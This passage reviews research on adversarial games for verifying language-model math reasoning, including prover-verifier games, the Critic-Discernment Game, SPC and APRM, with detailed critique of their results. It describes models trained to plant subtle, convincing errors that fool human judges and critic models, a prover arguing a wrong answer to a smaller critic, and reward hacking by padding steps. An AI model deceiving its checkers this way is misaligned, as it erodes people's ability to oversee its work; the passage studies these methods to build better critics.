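In the main human test, 75 contractors judged solutions to test-set problems, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. They saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions. The researchers had 15,983 judgments after excluding four people who did no better than chance.

The researchers first trained a prover only to get the right answer. It learned to solve each problem several ways in one long text, and later in training its solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, reports that people made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones. The helpful prover from the game didn't have this problem. Contractors judged its solutions more accurately and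 faster with each round, and by the end they did about as well as on solutions from the untrained model. The paper shows the accuracies only in charts, so the direction of the differences is clearer than their size.

The abstract also reports that people became worse at judging the injector's solutions as training went on. The evidence for this is much thinner and comes from an earlier pilot, in which ten contractors had a minute for each solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Their accuracy would have risen with practice but fallen with fatigue, so a decline could reflect tired judges as well as subtler errors. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed and say that accuracy on these solutions was comparatively high throughout.

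Other evidence does suggest that the errors became subtler. When GPT-4 rated small portions of the injector's solutions, the worst portion stayed bad in every round while the average improved, so the flaw became confined to one part of an otherwise sound solution. In an example from OpenAI's summary, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In the first round, the injector correctly finds that Shawna is 9 but then claims that 5 × 9 is 36. In the third round, it makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya, which makes her 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic is now right, so a reader has to return to the question to find the mistake.

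Errors that mislead both a small model and people would be useful for training critics, because human reviewers need the most help with those. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the injector to produce training material for models that write critiques. But the injector's skill is a hazard for anyone who relies on people to check a model's work. The game does not prepare human readers for the final injector. The critic trains on each round's deceptive solutions before it faces the next round's, but the contractors never learned whether their verdicts were right. The injector and the helpful prover are also the same model under two prompts, so a developer who released the helpful prover would release its ability to deceive as well.

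### The cost in accuracy and later work

According to OpenAI, training the helpful prover to write legible solutions raised its accuracy about half as much as training for correct answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two accuracies at 60% and 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a *legibility tax*. They suspected that part of it was avoidable, because their prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text.

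Kim and Lee used separate models to solve problems and to make the solutions checkable, as Kirchner and colleagues had proposed. They train the solver only for correct answers, then freeze it. The translator rewrites the solver's solutions so that a small critic can check them. It must keep the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong, and it loses reward for making a wrong answer look convincing. As before, an injector writes persuasive wrong solutions. It receives the correct answer so that it can avoid it.

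With Llama-2-7B as the base model, the solver scored 57.0% on a grade-school test, and its solutions scored 56.9% after translation. Kim and Lee's own version of the ordinary game scored 22.3%. The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage, because the ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee concede may explain some of its low score. They ran no human study, so they did not test whether people find the translated solutions easier to check.

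Another follow-up, *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), extends the equilibrium results to games with several provers. It also shows that the protocol of Anil and colleagues has theoretical limitations, and criticises Kirchner and colleagues for training only on that protocol. A later follow-up, *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), points out that researchers disagree about what legibility is. Some measure how well a weak critic can reject bad answers, and others ask whether a person can follow the reasoning.

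*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tests a weaker critic that had no adversarial training. Sonnet 4.6, the prover, received the correct answer to a graduate-level science question and had to defend a wrong one for up to twelve rounds. Haiku 4.5, the critic, accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers (6.1%). It accepted 18 (9.1%) when the prover was also told that the critic was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence. The prover followed written instructions and never trained against this critic, so these rates don't show how Haiku would fare against an injector like that of Kirchner and colleagues.

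### The Critic-Discernment Game

Errors can also be planted in the critique, as in the Critic-Discernment Game from Wang, Li and colleagues' *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025). A solver answers a mathematics problem, and a program compares the answer with the key. If the answer is wrong, a *helpful critic* points out the mistake without correcting it. If the answer is right, a *misleading critic*, the injector in this game, invents a mistake to persuade the solver to change its answer. The solver isn't told which kind of critic it faces and must decide whether to keep or revise its solution.

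In the baker example, a misleading critic might claim that the 70 rolls sold should be subtracted after the bagging. If the solver accepts this claim and changes 13 to another number, the misleading critic wins. The table lists the rewards, where $\eta$ is a bonus for solving the problem on the first attempt.

| First answer | Critic | Final answer | Solver's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
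| right | misleading | right | $1 + \eta$ | 0 |
| right | misleading | wrong | $\eta$ | 1 |
| wrong | helpful | right | 1 | 1 |
| wrong | helpful | wrong | 0 | 0 |

The solver and the helpful critic win together, while the misleading critic wins only when the solver loses. After each round, Wang and colleagues fine-tune every player on its own successful outputs. They keep a misleading critique only if it fools the solver in more than 75% of repeated attempts, and a helpful one only if it leads to a correction in more than 50%.

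After two rounds, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 85.3% to 86.8% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and from 49.4% to 51.7% on 500 harder problems from MATH. One round had brought almost no improvement, which Wang and colleagues attributed to a misleading critic that was still too weak. Training the model on its own correct solutions gave about the same gains, reaching 87.2% and 50.8%.

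The game helped more when the model had to judge a step. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the first error in the solver's wrong solutions to problems it usually got right, then asked the solver whether a given step was correct. The game raised its accuracy from 55.4%, little better than guessing, to 67.5% on MATH, and from 64.4% to 69.3% on GSM8K. Training on correct solutions alone also produced part of this improvement. On MATH, it raised the F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms, from 64.4 to 67.4, while the game raised it to 71.4.

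Only right answers get a misleading critic, so a solver could learn to recognise the critic's style and win without checking its own work. The step test contains no critique, so the solver's gains on it can't come from that shortcut. When Wang and colleagues removed either critic, the solver became worse than the original model at reviewing its own answers to MATH problems. They think that a solver trained with only one kind of critic learns either to trust every objection or to ignore them all.

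The game trains a better solver, which Wang and colleagues used for all their benchmark tests. The helpful critic is trained too, but it sees only wrong solutions, so it gets no practice in deciding whether a solution contains an error. Its reward depends on the solver's final answer, so a vague or mistaken objection earns full reward if it prompts the solver to start again and get the problem right.

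## SPC: planted wrong steps in mathematical solutions

Self-Play Critic (SPC), which Chen and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, moves the contest from whole solutions to single steps. The critic writes a short critique of the step that the injector changed and ends with a verdict on that step alone. Both players start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They first learn their roles from human-labelled steps and then play two rounds.

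### Learning the roles from human labels

Chen and colleagues built the injector's training data from pairs of right and wrong steps in PRM800K, the dataset of Lightman and colleagues. GPT-4 had to explain how to turn each right step into the wrong one, choosing one of five types of error and pretending that it had not seen the wrong step. The injector learned from about 13,000 of these explanations to produce both the reasoning and the wrong step from the right step alone. The wrong steps came from a fine-tuned GPT-4, so the injector's training starts from mistakes that a model really made, much as Break-It-Fix-It started from programmers' own errors.

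The table lists the five types, each with one example from the prompt. The last column gives an invented illustration based on the baker's second step, "96 − 70 = 26 rolls left over".

| Type of error | Example in the prompt | Baker's step after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Logical error | systematic counting error | "Leaving out the first and last trays, 80 − 70 = 10 are left over" |
| Calculation error | incorrect simplification | "96 − 70 = 36 are left over" |
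| Misunderstood conditions | misread requirements | "70 rolls are left over" |
| Wrong rule, formula or property | misapplied property of complex numbers | "Adding the rolls sold, 96 + 70 = 166 are left over" |
| Wrong approach | incomplete solution | "96 ÷ 2 = 48 bags" |

To make the critic's first training data, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, critiqued steps from PRM800K. Its critiques were long and often lacked a clear conclusion, so GPT-4o rewrote each as a summary of the solution so far, a brief critique of the last step and a verdict. The steps were evenly split between right and wrong, but keeping only the critiques that agreed with the human labels left 9,400 critiques of right steps and 12,400 of wrong ones.

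### Planting and checking a step

The solutions come from three ordinary LLMs, the *solvers*, which have between 7 and 32 billion parameters and work on problems from PRM800K's training set. Each solver tries every problem four times, and Chen and colleagues drop the problems that it never gets right. About 90% of the training data comes from problems that the solver gets right once or twice, and the rest comes from easier ones. The injector receives one randomly chosen step from each correct solution.

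The paper's worked example converts the binary number 1011001 to base 4. The solution splits the digits into pairs from the right (1, 01, 10, 01), which give the base-4 digits 1, 1, 2 and 1. The correct last step writes the answer as 1121. The injector's output declares a calculation error and gives 11121 instead, which changes the answer's value from 89 to 345 in decimal. The critic detects the extra digit, so it gets +1 and the injector gets −1.

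A changed step reaches the critic only if it passes a validity check, in which the solver that wrote the solution repeatedly tries to complete it. The solver must succeed at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the changed one. For most of the training problems, the solver succeeds no more than half the time from the start, so the rule probably favours steps after which the hard part of the problem is over.

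### Rewards and offline updates

An attempt by the injector can end in three ways, and the injector's training data contain equal numbers of each, 2,000 per round.

| Outcome | Injector's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The change fails the check | −1 | none: the critic never sees it |
| The change passes and the critic catches it | −1 | +1 |
| The change passes and the critic misses it | +1 | −1 |

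The injector loses as much for a real error that the critic catches as for a harmless rewording. The injector of Juneja and colleagues always scores higher for a real error than for a failed attempt, but SPC rewards a real error only if the critic also misses it. Of the first injector's attempts, 21.5% passed the check with one of the solvers, and the first critic missed 20.6% of the errors that passed, so only about one attempt in 23 earned +1. Equal shares keep these rare successes from being lost among the failures.

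The critic trains on a mixture of valid errors and untouched correct steps. Half of its stored critiques reached the right verdict and earned +1, and the other half earned −1. Chen and colleagues also have the critic write four critiques of each planted error. When some are right and others wrong, both kinds enter the training data with the same input, so the rewarded and punished examples differ only in the critique. After one round, the critic scored 75.0% on ProcessBench, the main test, without these pairs and 76.8% with them.

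The updates are *offline*, meaning that the models first play all of a round's games with fixed weights, and training then uses the stored results. For an output $y$ to an input $x$, the update follows

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\;\hat{A}(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x), \qquad \hat{A} = R - b - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that played the games and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. The last factor of the update is the change in the weights that would make $y$ more likely, and the sign of $\hat{A}$ determines whether the weights move in that direction or the opposite one. The reward $R$ is +1 or −1, and $b$ is the average reward in the data. In the injector's data $b$ is −1/3, so $\hat{A}$ is 4/3 for a success and −2/3 for a failure. In the critic's data $b$ is 0. The ratio at the front corrects for changes in the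 model since the games. If the model has become twice as likely to produce an output, that output counts twice as much. The KL term, weighted by $\beta = 0.1$, penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point.

*Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) uses a newer game in which the injector writes text with unsupported claims and the critic must detect them. As in SPC, the critic begins with supervised training, but both players then train with GRPO instead of SPC's offline updates.

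Injector-0 and Critic-0 are the players after supervised training. Their games in the first round produce the data for training Injector-1 and Critic-1. The second round pairs Injector-1 with the older Critic-0. Training then restarts from Injector-0 and Critic-0 on the data from both rounds, producing Injector-2 and Critic-2. Critic-2 has therefore trained on errors from two injectors, but no injector has trained against a critic improved by the game. Chen and colleagues have published the critic's training data along with Critic-0 and Critic-2, so others can repeat the critic's last training step without replaying the games.

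### Scores on single steps

Chen and colleagues tested SPC on three benchmarks and changed the task in two of them. In its original version, *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asks a model to read a whole solution and either name the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, which asks for every wrong section in a long chain of reasoning. The chains average 16 sections, and most sections are sound.

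In SPC's version, the solution stops at one step, and the critic judges only whether that step is right. Half of the test steps are wrong, so guessing scores 50%. Chen and colleagues argue that this setup is closer to practical use, because a critic can reject a bad step as soon as a solver writes it. The first four rows of the table show SPC's progress, and the rest show competing models.

| Critic | ProcessBench | PRM800K | DeltaBench |
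|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 62.8 | 52.8 | 48.2 |
| SPC, round 0 (human labels only) | 70.8 | 71.0 | 54.9 |
| SPC, round 1 | 76.8 | 72.8 | 58.8 |
| SPC, round 2 | 77.7 | 75.8 | 60.5 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K, same size | 69.7 | 73.6 | 58.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.2 | 71.4 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o | 70.1 | 68.5 | 49.9 |

SPC outscored every competitor on all three benchmarks, though the competitors are models from 2024 and early 2025. Self-play improved the critic by 6.9 points on ProcessBench, 4.8 on PRM800K and 5.6 on DeltaBench. The supervised stage before it improved the critic more, by 8.0, 18.2 and 6.7 points. That stage used manual step-level annotation, although Chen and colleagues describe their method as removing the need for it.

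Most of the game's benefit on ProcessBench came in the first round. The second round added 0.9 points, and the score on the hardest group of problems fell from 70.3 to 69.2. With 3,400 test steps, the sampling error of either round's score is about 0.7 points, so the 0.9-point gain could be partly chance. The second round gained more on the other two benchmarks.

Scores on the new task are a poor guide to performance on the old one. On PRM800K, the final critic accepts 74.8% of sound steps. If its false alarms were independent, it would accept every step of a sound eight-step solution only about 10% of the time (0.748⁸). False alarms tend to cluster on difficult solutions, so the true figure would be higher, but a critic still needs to accept sound steps far more reliably to do well on whole solutions. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses the original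 ProcessBench task and reports its best overall result for a PRM trained with additional large-scale step-level supervision.

The step counts in the recast ProcessBench are also puzzling. Chen and colleagues report 1,700 wrong steps from flawed solutions and 1,700 right steps from sound ones, but the benchmark has 2,221 flawed solutions and only 1,179 sound ones. Exactly 1,700 solutions reach the right final answer, so the researchers may have sorted solutions by their final answers rather than by whether they contained errors. If so, some of the "right" steps come from the 521 solutions that Zheng and colleagues found to reach the right answer despite an error, and some of those steps could be wrong.

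### Errors caught and sound steps accepted

A critic's average can rise because it catches more errors or because it raises fewer false alarms, so the next table separates the two. "Caught" is the share of wrong steps that the critic rejects, and "accepted" is the share of correct steps that it passes.

| SPC critic | PRM800K: caught | PRM800K: accepted | DeltaBench: caught | DeltaBench: accepted |
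|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 74.2 | 67.8 | 64.0 | 45.9 |
| Round 1 | 86.1 | 59.4 | 49.3 | 68.4 |
| Round 2 | 76.9 | 74.8 | 52.8 | 68.2 |

On DeltaBench, the critic caught 52.8% of errors after the game, down from 64.0% before it. Its average rose because it accepted 68.2% of right steps, up from 45.9%. The critic still got better at telling wrong steps from right ones. Before the game, at round 0, it rejected wrong steps only about 10 points more often than right ones, and by round 2 the gap was 21 points. But a developer who mainly wants to catch errors in long reasoning would catch fewer with the round 2 critic, which misses almost half of them.

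The first round made the critic more suspicious on PRM800K, where it caught more errors but rejected more sound steps, and more lenient on DeltaBench. DeltaBench's solutions come from reasoning models and average more than 4,000 tokens (word fragments), while the training solutions were short. Weighting right and wrong verdicts equally in training does not determine how suspicious the critic will be, since a wrong verdict can be either a missed error or a false alarm. SPC returns only a verdict, without a score, so a developer has no ready-made threshold to adjust when the critic is too strict or too lenient.

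### How often a flag is right

Half of the steps in these tests are wrong, but errors are much rarer in ordinary solutions. In ProcessBench, 521 of the 1,700 solutions with right answers contain an error, and solutions average five to nine steps, depending on the source of the problems, so first errors make up roughly 4% of steps. The share is below 1% for grade-school problems and above 6% for the hardest group. PRM800K is less representative of ordinary solutions, with only 73.1% of labelled steps correct, because Lightman and colleagues mainly chose solutions with wrong answers that their best PRM had rated highly.

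Suppose that 5% of steps are wrong and that the round 2 critic performs as it did on PRM800K. Out of 1,000 steps, 50 are wrong and the critic flags about 38 of them. It also flags 25.2% of the 950 right steps, or about 239. Only 38 of the 277 or so flags, about 14%, point to a real error. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the steps is wrong, the critic catches a share $r$ of these and accepts a share $s$ of the right steps, then the share of flags that are correct is

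$$\frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)}.$$

| Share of steps that are wrong | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 50% (as in the test) | 75% |

If 5% of steps were wrong, then at the rates measured on DeltaBench about 8% of SPC's flags would be right, compared with 6% for the round 0 critic. A person who relied on SPC to find errors would spend most of their time on false alarms. Accepting more sound steps would help far more than catching more errors. If the critic caught every error but rejected a quarter of sound steps, only about 17% of its flags would be right.

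The same critic looks better as a filter. It accepts about 722 of the 1,000 steps in the example, and only about 12 of those are wrong. Filtering therefore lowers the error rate from 5% to 1.6%, but it also discards a quarter of the sound steps. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work it takes to replace a step.

### Guiding a solver during search

Replacing a step while a model is still solving a problem takes little compute. Chen and colleagues make the solver write one step at a time and show each step to the critic. If the critic rejects a step, the solver rewrites it, up to five times, and then moves on. The critic has no answer key at this stage.

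They tested the procedure on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems that Lightman and colleagues had kept out of PRM800K's training data, and on the problems of AIME 2024, a harder American contest. The table compares the procedure with *self-consistency*, which takes a majority vote over five solutions. The last two columns show results for the vote combined with a critic, either SPC or the PRM trained on PRM800K.

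| Solver and test | Alone | SPC | Vote | Vote + SPC | Vote + PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 47.0 | 54.5 | 55.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MATH500 | 78.0 | 83.0 | 82.0 | 85.2 | 84.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 87.7 | 92.3 | 92.2 | 94.0 | 91.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME | 4.27 | 5.63 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AIME | 14.4 | 17.7 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 16.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME | 53.8 | 52.6 | 70.0 | 73.3 | 73.3 |

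The critic raised every solver's score on MATH500 by about five points or more, and a single solution written with its guidance scored about as well as a vote over five unguided ones. Combining the critic with the vote gave the best result for each solver. It beat the vote combined with a PRM by 2.4 points for Llama, 0.6 for Qwen and 2.2 for the distilled R1 model, or 3 to 12 of the 500 problems.

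The AIME results are much weaker evidence because the contest has only thirty problems, each worth 3.33 points. Chen and colleagues highlight Qwen's score of 23.3% with SPC against 16.7% with the PRM, a difference between seven problems solved and five. For the distilled R1 model, the critic alone slightly lowered the score, and with the vote it did no better than the PRM. One would most like a small critic to help this model, because it is the strongest of the three solvers and a developer who wants good answers can start with the strongest solver available.

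### Mismatched players

In the first attempt at a second round, Injector-1 played Critic-1, as one would expect in self-play. Training on these games and those of the first round lowered the critic's ProcessBench score from 76.8% to 72.0%, not far above its starting point. The injector had won only 13.2% of the new games, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the critic overfitted and had little left to learn from such a weak opponent. Pairing Injector-1 with Critic-0 instead raised the injector's win rate to 32.5%, and the critic trained on that data reached 77.7%.

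The comparison doesn't establish that balance was the cause, because changing the opponent also changed whose critiques went into the training data. The result does show that another round can undo most of the previous round's progress, which matters for any plan to let the players improve each other indefinitely.

The injectors' results help explain the mismatch. The table gives the share of planted steps that derailed a Qwen2.5-7B solver and the win rate against each critic. The last row is for a version of Injector-1 trained only on steps that had passed the check, so it was never penalized for harmless changes.

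| Injector | Derails the solver | Wins against Critic-0 | Wins against Critic-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injector-0 | 21.5% | 20.6% | 12.1% |
| Injector-1 | 25.4% | 32.5% | 13.2% |
| Injector-2 | 33.6% | 30.3% | 14.8% |
| Injector-1, no penalty for failed changes | 12.1% | 19.6% | 8.7% |

The first round mainly taught the injector to fool the critic it had played, and the second mainly taught it to produce real errors. Together, these skills raised the share of attempts that both derailed the solver and fooled Critic-0 from about 4% to 8% after the first round and 10% after the second. Critic-1 missed only 13 to 15% of the errors from the later injectors, although it had trained on neither. That is encouraging, but both injectors had trained against Critic-0. Kirchner and colleagues tested their critics harder by training new attackers against each one. It is also unclear from the table how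 much of the final critic's gain came from the stronger injector, since the second round also doubled the training data.

Without the penalty for failed changes, the injector became worse than it was before the game. Only 12.1% of its changes derailed the solver, compared with 21.5% for Injector-0, and those that did were no better at fooling Critic-0. Apparently, the injector learned what a real error is from its failed attempts and lost that knowledge when trained only on the successful ones.

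## APRM: a step-corrupting model against a step-scoring model

Juneja and colleagues released Adversarially Trained Process Reward Models (APRM) in November 2025 and presented it at ICML in 2026. Its validity check is faster than SPC's because it compares the altered step directly with the correct one, without running a solver. The two players can therefore train against each other almost continuously. The critic is a PRM that gives each step a probability of being right, so a developer can choose how strict to make it, which SPC's critic does not allow.

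### Rewards and training schedule

The rewards match the baker's first payoff table. The injector earns +1 for a real error that the critic misses, 0 for a real error that the critic catches, and −1 for a change that leaves the step correct. The critic earns +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The game is general-sum because a caught error gives the critic +1 and the injector 0.

Because a caught error earns 0, the injector has a safe option. Suppose a change is a real error with probability $v$ and the critic misses a real error with probability $m$. The injector's expected reward is $vm - (1-v)$. A blatant mistake that is always a real error and always caught earns 0. A subtle change with $v = 0.6$ and $m = 0.5$ earns $0.3 - 0.4 = -0.1$, so the injector does better with the blatant mistake. At that $v$, the subtle change does better than the blatant one only if the critic misses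 more than two thirds of such errors. Under SPC's rewards, the blatant mistake would earn −1 and the subtle change −0.4, so the injector would do better with the subtle change. In APRM, subtle changes earn the injector more only once it can reliably produce real errors.

Both players start from Llama-3.1-8B and learn through PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. One player takes five updates while the other stays frozen, and then they swap. Training lasts 5,000 steps, so if each step is one update, the players swap about a thousand times. Juneja and colleagues also penalise each player for straying from its starting behaviour and use an optimiser designed for games, for which they offer a convergence theorem.

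Half of the critic's training examples are untouched correct steps, and the rest contain errors from the current injector and earlier versions of it. The older errors keep the critic from forgetting how to detect simple mistakes while it learns to detect new ones. Kirchner and colleagues similarly kept the solutions of earlier provers.

### How the check labels a step

The check begins with four filters, and a rewritten step must pass all of them:

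- It must be between half and twice as long as the correct step.
- Its meaning must be close but not too close. A small embedding model, which turns sentences into lists of numbers, must give the two steps a similarity between 0.5 and 0.9.
- It must not be identical to the correct step.
- Turning one step into the other must take few edits, at most 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These filters stop the injector from earning its reward with nonsense or an unrelated sentence. The upper limit on similarity may also remove some of the subtlest errors, because changing one digit can leave a sentence's embedding almost unchanged.

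A step that passes goes on to seven more tests. The table shows how they apply to the baker's second step, changed from "96 − 70 = 26" to "96 − 70 = 36".

| Test | Returns 1 when | "96 − 70 = 36" |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | the two steps, written as formulas, are not equivalent | 1 |
| Numeric | the two steps give different values on some test input | 1 |
| Legal algebra | the new step does something forbidden, such as dividing by zero | 0 |
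| Theorem conditions | the new step uses a theorem whose conditions do not hold | 0 |
| Units | the new step mixes or silently swaps units | 0 |
| Shared terms | the steps share 50% to 95% of their numbers, names and operators | 1 |
| Variable roles | a symbol stands for something different from before | 0 |

As printed, the final rule labels a step incorrect only if all seven tests return 1. The baker's step fails four of them, so the rule would label 36 as correct. Almost no step would count as an error, because it would have to get the value wrong, break a rule of algebra, misuse a theorem, confuse its units and change the meaning of a symbol all at once. The injector would lose 1 on nearly every attempt, and the critic would earn its reward by accepting obvious mistakes.

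A critic trained this way would hardly improve any solver, so the code probably uses a different rule from the one in the paper. Requiring only one test to return 1 would not work either, because the rule would then label some true statements as errors. For example, "96 = 70 + 26" is true, but it shares four of six distinct terms with the original, so the shared-terms test returns 1. The most sensible reading is that the shared-terms test is another closeness filter and that any one of the other six can then establish an error. The printed rule also gives no value when a step has no formula to compare and the symbolic and numeric tests abstain. Without the exact rule, nobody can estimate from the paper how many of the critic's training labels are wrong.

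Under any of these rules, the check compares a step with one reference solution. Suppose the injector replaced the baker's second step with "70 ÷ 2 = 35 bags sold". This step is true and the solution can still reach 13 from it, but it is not equivalent to the reference step. The closeness filters should discard most such cases. APRM also needs a worked solution for every problem, whereas SPC can start from an answer key. But APRM can in principle label a step as wrong even when the solution still reaches the right answer, which SPC's check cannot do.

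### How the planted errors changed

Juneja and colleagues illustrate the injector's progress with a problem about a die whose faces show 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers on the die double, and if it is even, all the even numbers halve. The task is to find the probability of rolling a 2 on the second roll.

Two of the six faces are odd, so the first roll is odd with probability 1/3. The faces then become 2, 2, 6, 4, 6 and 8, and the chance of a 2 is 2/6. With probability 2/3 the first roll is even, the faces become 1, 1, 3, 2, 3 and 4, and the chance is 1/6. The answer is

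$$\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac26 + \tfrac23\cdot\tfrac16 = \tfrac29.$$

| Training step | Planted error | What a critic needs to notice |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | "three odd numbers 1, 3" and "three even numbers 2, 4, 6, 8" | the counts contradict the lists beside them |
| 1,000 | after an odd roll, every number doubles, giving 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16 | the problem doubles only the odd numbers |
| 3,000 | the two chances, 2/6 and 1/6, average to 1/4 | the two cases are not equally likely |

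At step 500, a reader can find the error without looking at the problem. At step 1,000, the doubling is correct arithmetic, and a reader can find the mistake only by checking the problem statement. At step 3,000, the faces, the probability of each case and the sums are all correct, but the injector takes a plain average where it needs a weighted one. Kirchner and colleagues' injector similarly progressed from wrong arithmetic to a misread question.

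The researchers selected this one problem, and the three errors occur at different points in the solution, so the example cannot show how common each kind of error was. It does suggest that the injector can learn to be subtle despite having a safe option.

### Solver accuracy and the reported averages

Juneja and colleagues tested the critic by using it to guide four solvers in their search for solutions. The solvers were OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 3, with 12 and 27 billion. One rival method, tree of thoughts, prompts a model to explore and compare several partial solutions without a trained critic. The strongest rival with a trained critic was ReST-MCTS, whose PRM learns from steps scored during a tree search. All methods had the same amount of computing power at test time. The table gives the mean score over the four solvers, calculated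 from the paper's full results.

| Benchmark | Tree of thoughts | ReST-MCTS | APRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 85.2 | 89.3 | 88.5 |
| JEEBench | 62.7 | 64.6 | 67.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 74.0 | 73.4 | 78.6 |
| AIME25 | 82.3 | 83.9 | 86.4 |
| AMC | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.3 |

Juneja and colleagues report that APRM beats ReST-MCTS by 3.4 points on average, but the plain mean of their scores on the five benchmarks gives a lead of 2.3 points. The paper's averages are not plain means. For example, when GPT-OSS-20B solves each problem several times and takes a vote, its five scores have a mean of 58.1, but the printed average is 62.2.

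Weighting every problem equally explains most of the difference. The scores of the methods without a trained critic fit test sets of 250, 250, 236, 83 and 30 problems, in the order of the table. For instance, 48.4% on JEEBench is 121 problems out of 250. With this weighting, the vote scores 62.2, as printed. The sizes imply that the researchers used half of MATH500. They also suggest that the headings "AIME25" and "AMC" are swapped, because AIME has thirty problems a year and is the harder contest.

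The next table gives APRM's lead over ReST-MCTS, in points, under each way of averaging.

| Solver | Printed averages | Plain mean of benchmarks | Every problem counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 12.6 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Mean | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

No column has a mean of 3.4. The 12.6-point lead for Gemma-3-27B comes from a printed average of 72.6 for ReST-MCTS, but that row's five scores average 82.6 when every problem counts equally. The 72.6 is almost certainly a misprint, and correcting it lowers the mean of the first column from 4.6 to 2.1.

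The misprint also affects one of the paper's main arguments. Juneja and colleagues argue that critics trained on fixed data stop helping as solvers get stronger, citing ReST-MCTS's fall from 1.6 points ahead of tree of thoughts with Gemma-3-12B to 7.6 points behind with Gemma-3-27B. The corrected average puts ReST-MCTS 2.4 points ahead with the larger model, so its lead does not decline. APRM's lead over tree of thoughts does grow, from about 3.3 points with the smallest solver to between 4 and 5 with the others. APRM's claimed average lead of 4.2 points over the best prompting method also holds when every problem counts equally.

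Juneja and colleagues also claim, in the paper and on their project page, that APRM leads ReST-MCTS by 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The scores show a lead of 3.1 points on JEEBench and 5.2 on OlympiadBench, so the claim probably names the wrong benchmark. On MATH500, which is closest to the training data, APRM tied with ReST-MCTS for one solver and trailed it for the other three, so its whole advantage comes from problems that are less like the training data. That pattern supports the argument that an injector that learns prepares a critic for unfamiliar errors, though the effect is smaller than reported. For each solver, the lead is 14 to 28 problems out of 849.

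On SciBench, a set of university-level science problems, APRM scored 1.2 to 1.7 points higher than ReST-MCTS with every solver. But the smallest solver, Gemma-3-12B, did better with tree of thoughts, which uses neither critic, scoring 47.6% against 43.2% with APRM.

The most direct test of the critic used part of PRM800K's test set, in which people had labelled the steps. Juneja and colleagues' chart shows APRM scoring higher than the other methods on accuracy, precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of errors caught). Training APRM took 72 GPU-hours, compared with 60 for ReST-MCTS.

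### Using the critic as a reward

Juneja and colleagues also used the critic to train a solver. They trained Gemma-3-12B on MATH with GRPO under three rewards. One depended only on whether the final answer was correct, and the other two added PRM scores.

| Reward | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.8 | 43.2 | 35.6 |
| Final answer only | 80.0 | 48.2 | 40.0 |
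| Final answer + ReST-MCTS PRM | 83.0 | 51.6 | 43.2 |
| Final answer + APRM | 86.8 | 58.6 | 48.0 |

APRM's lead over ReST-MCTS is larger here than in search, at 3.8 points on MATH500 and 7.0 on JEEBench. It also came first on the other two benchmarks. The gain over the untrained model is hard to interpret because the "before training" scores are identical to the same model's scores in the search experiment, where it voted over several solutions. If the trained models answered only once, the table understates the gain from training.

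The reward adds up the critic's probabilities for all the steps, which is a known weakness. If the critic gives each of the baker's three steps 0.9, the solution's reward is 2.7. Splitting the same work into six steps at 0.9 each would raise it to 5.4, and even with one wrong step scored at 0.1, the total would be 4.6. *Stop Summation* identifies this kind of summing as the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs, where the solver collects high-scoring steps instead of reasoning better. It proposes using the lowest score among the remaining steps, which would reduce the reward for the padded solution with a wrong step to 0.1. In Juneja and colleagues' experiment, the reward for the final answer probably limited the problem, since accuracy rose on every benchmark.

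### Larger players

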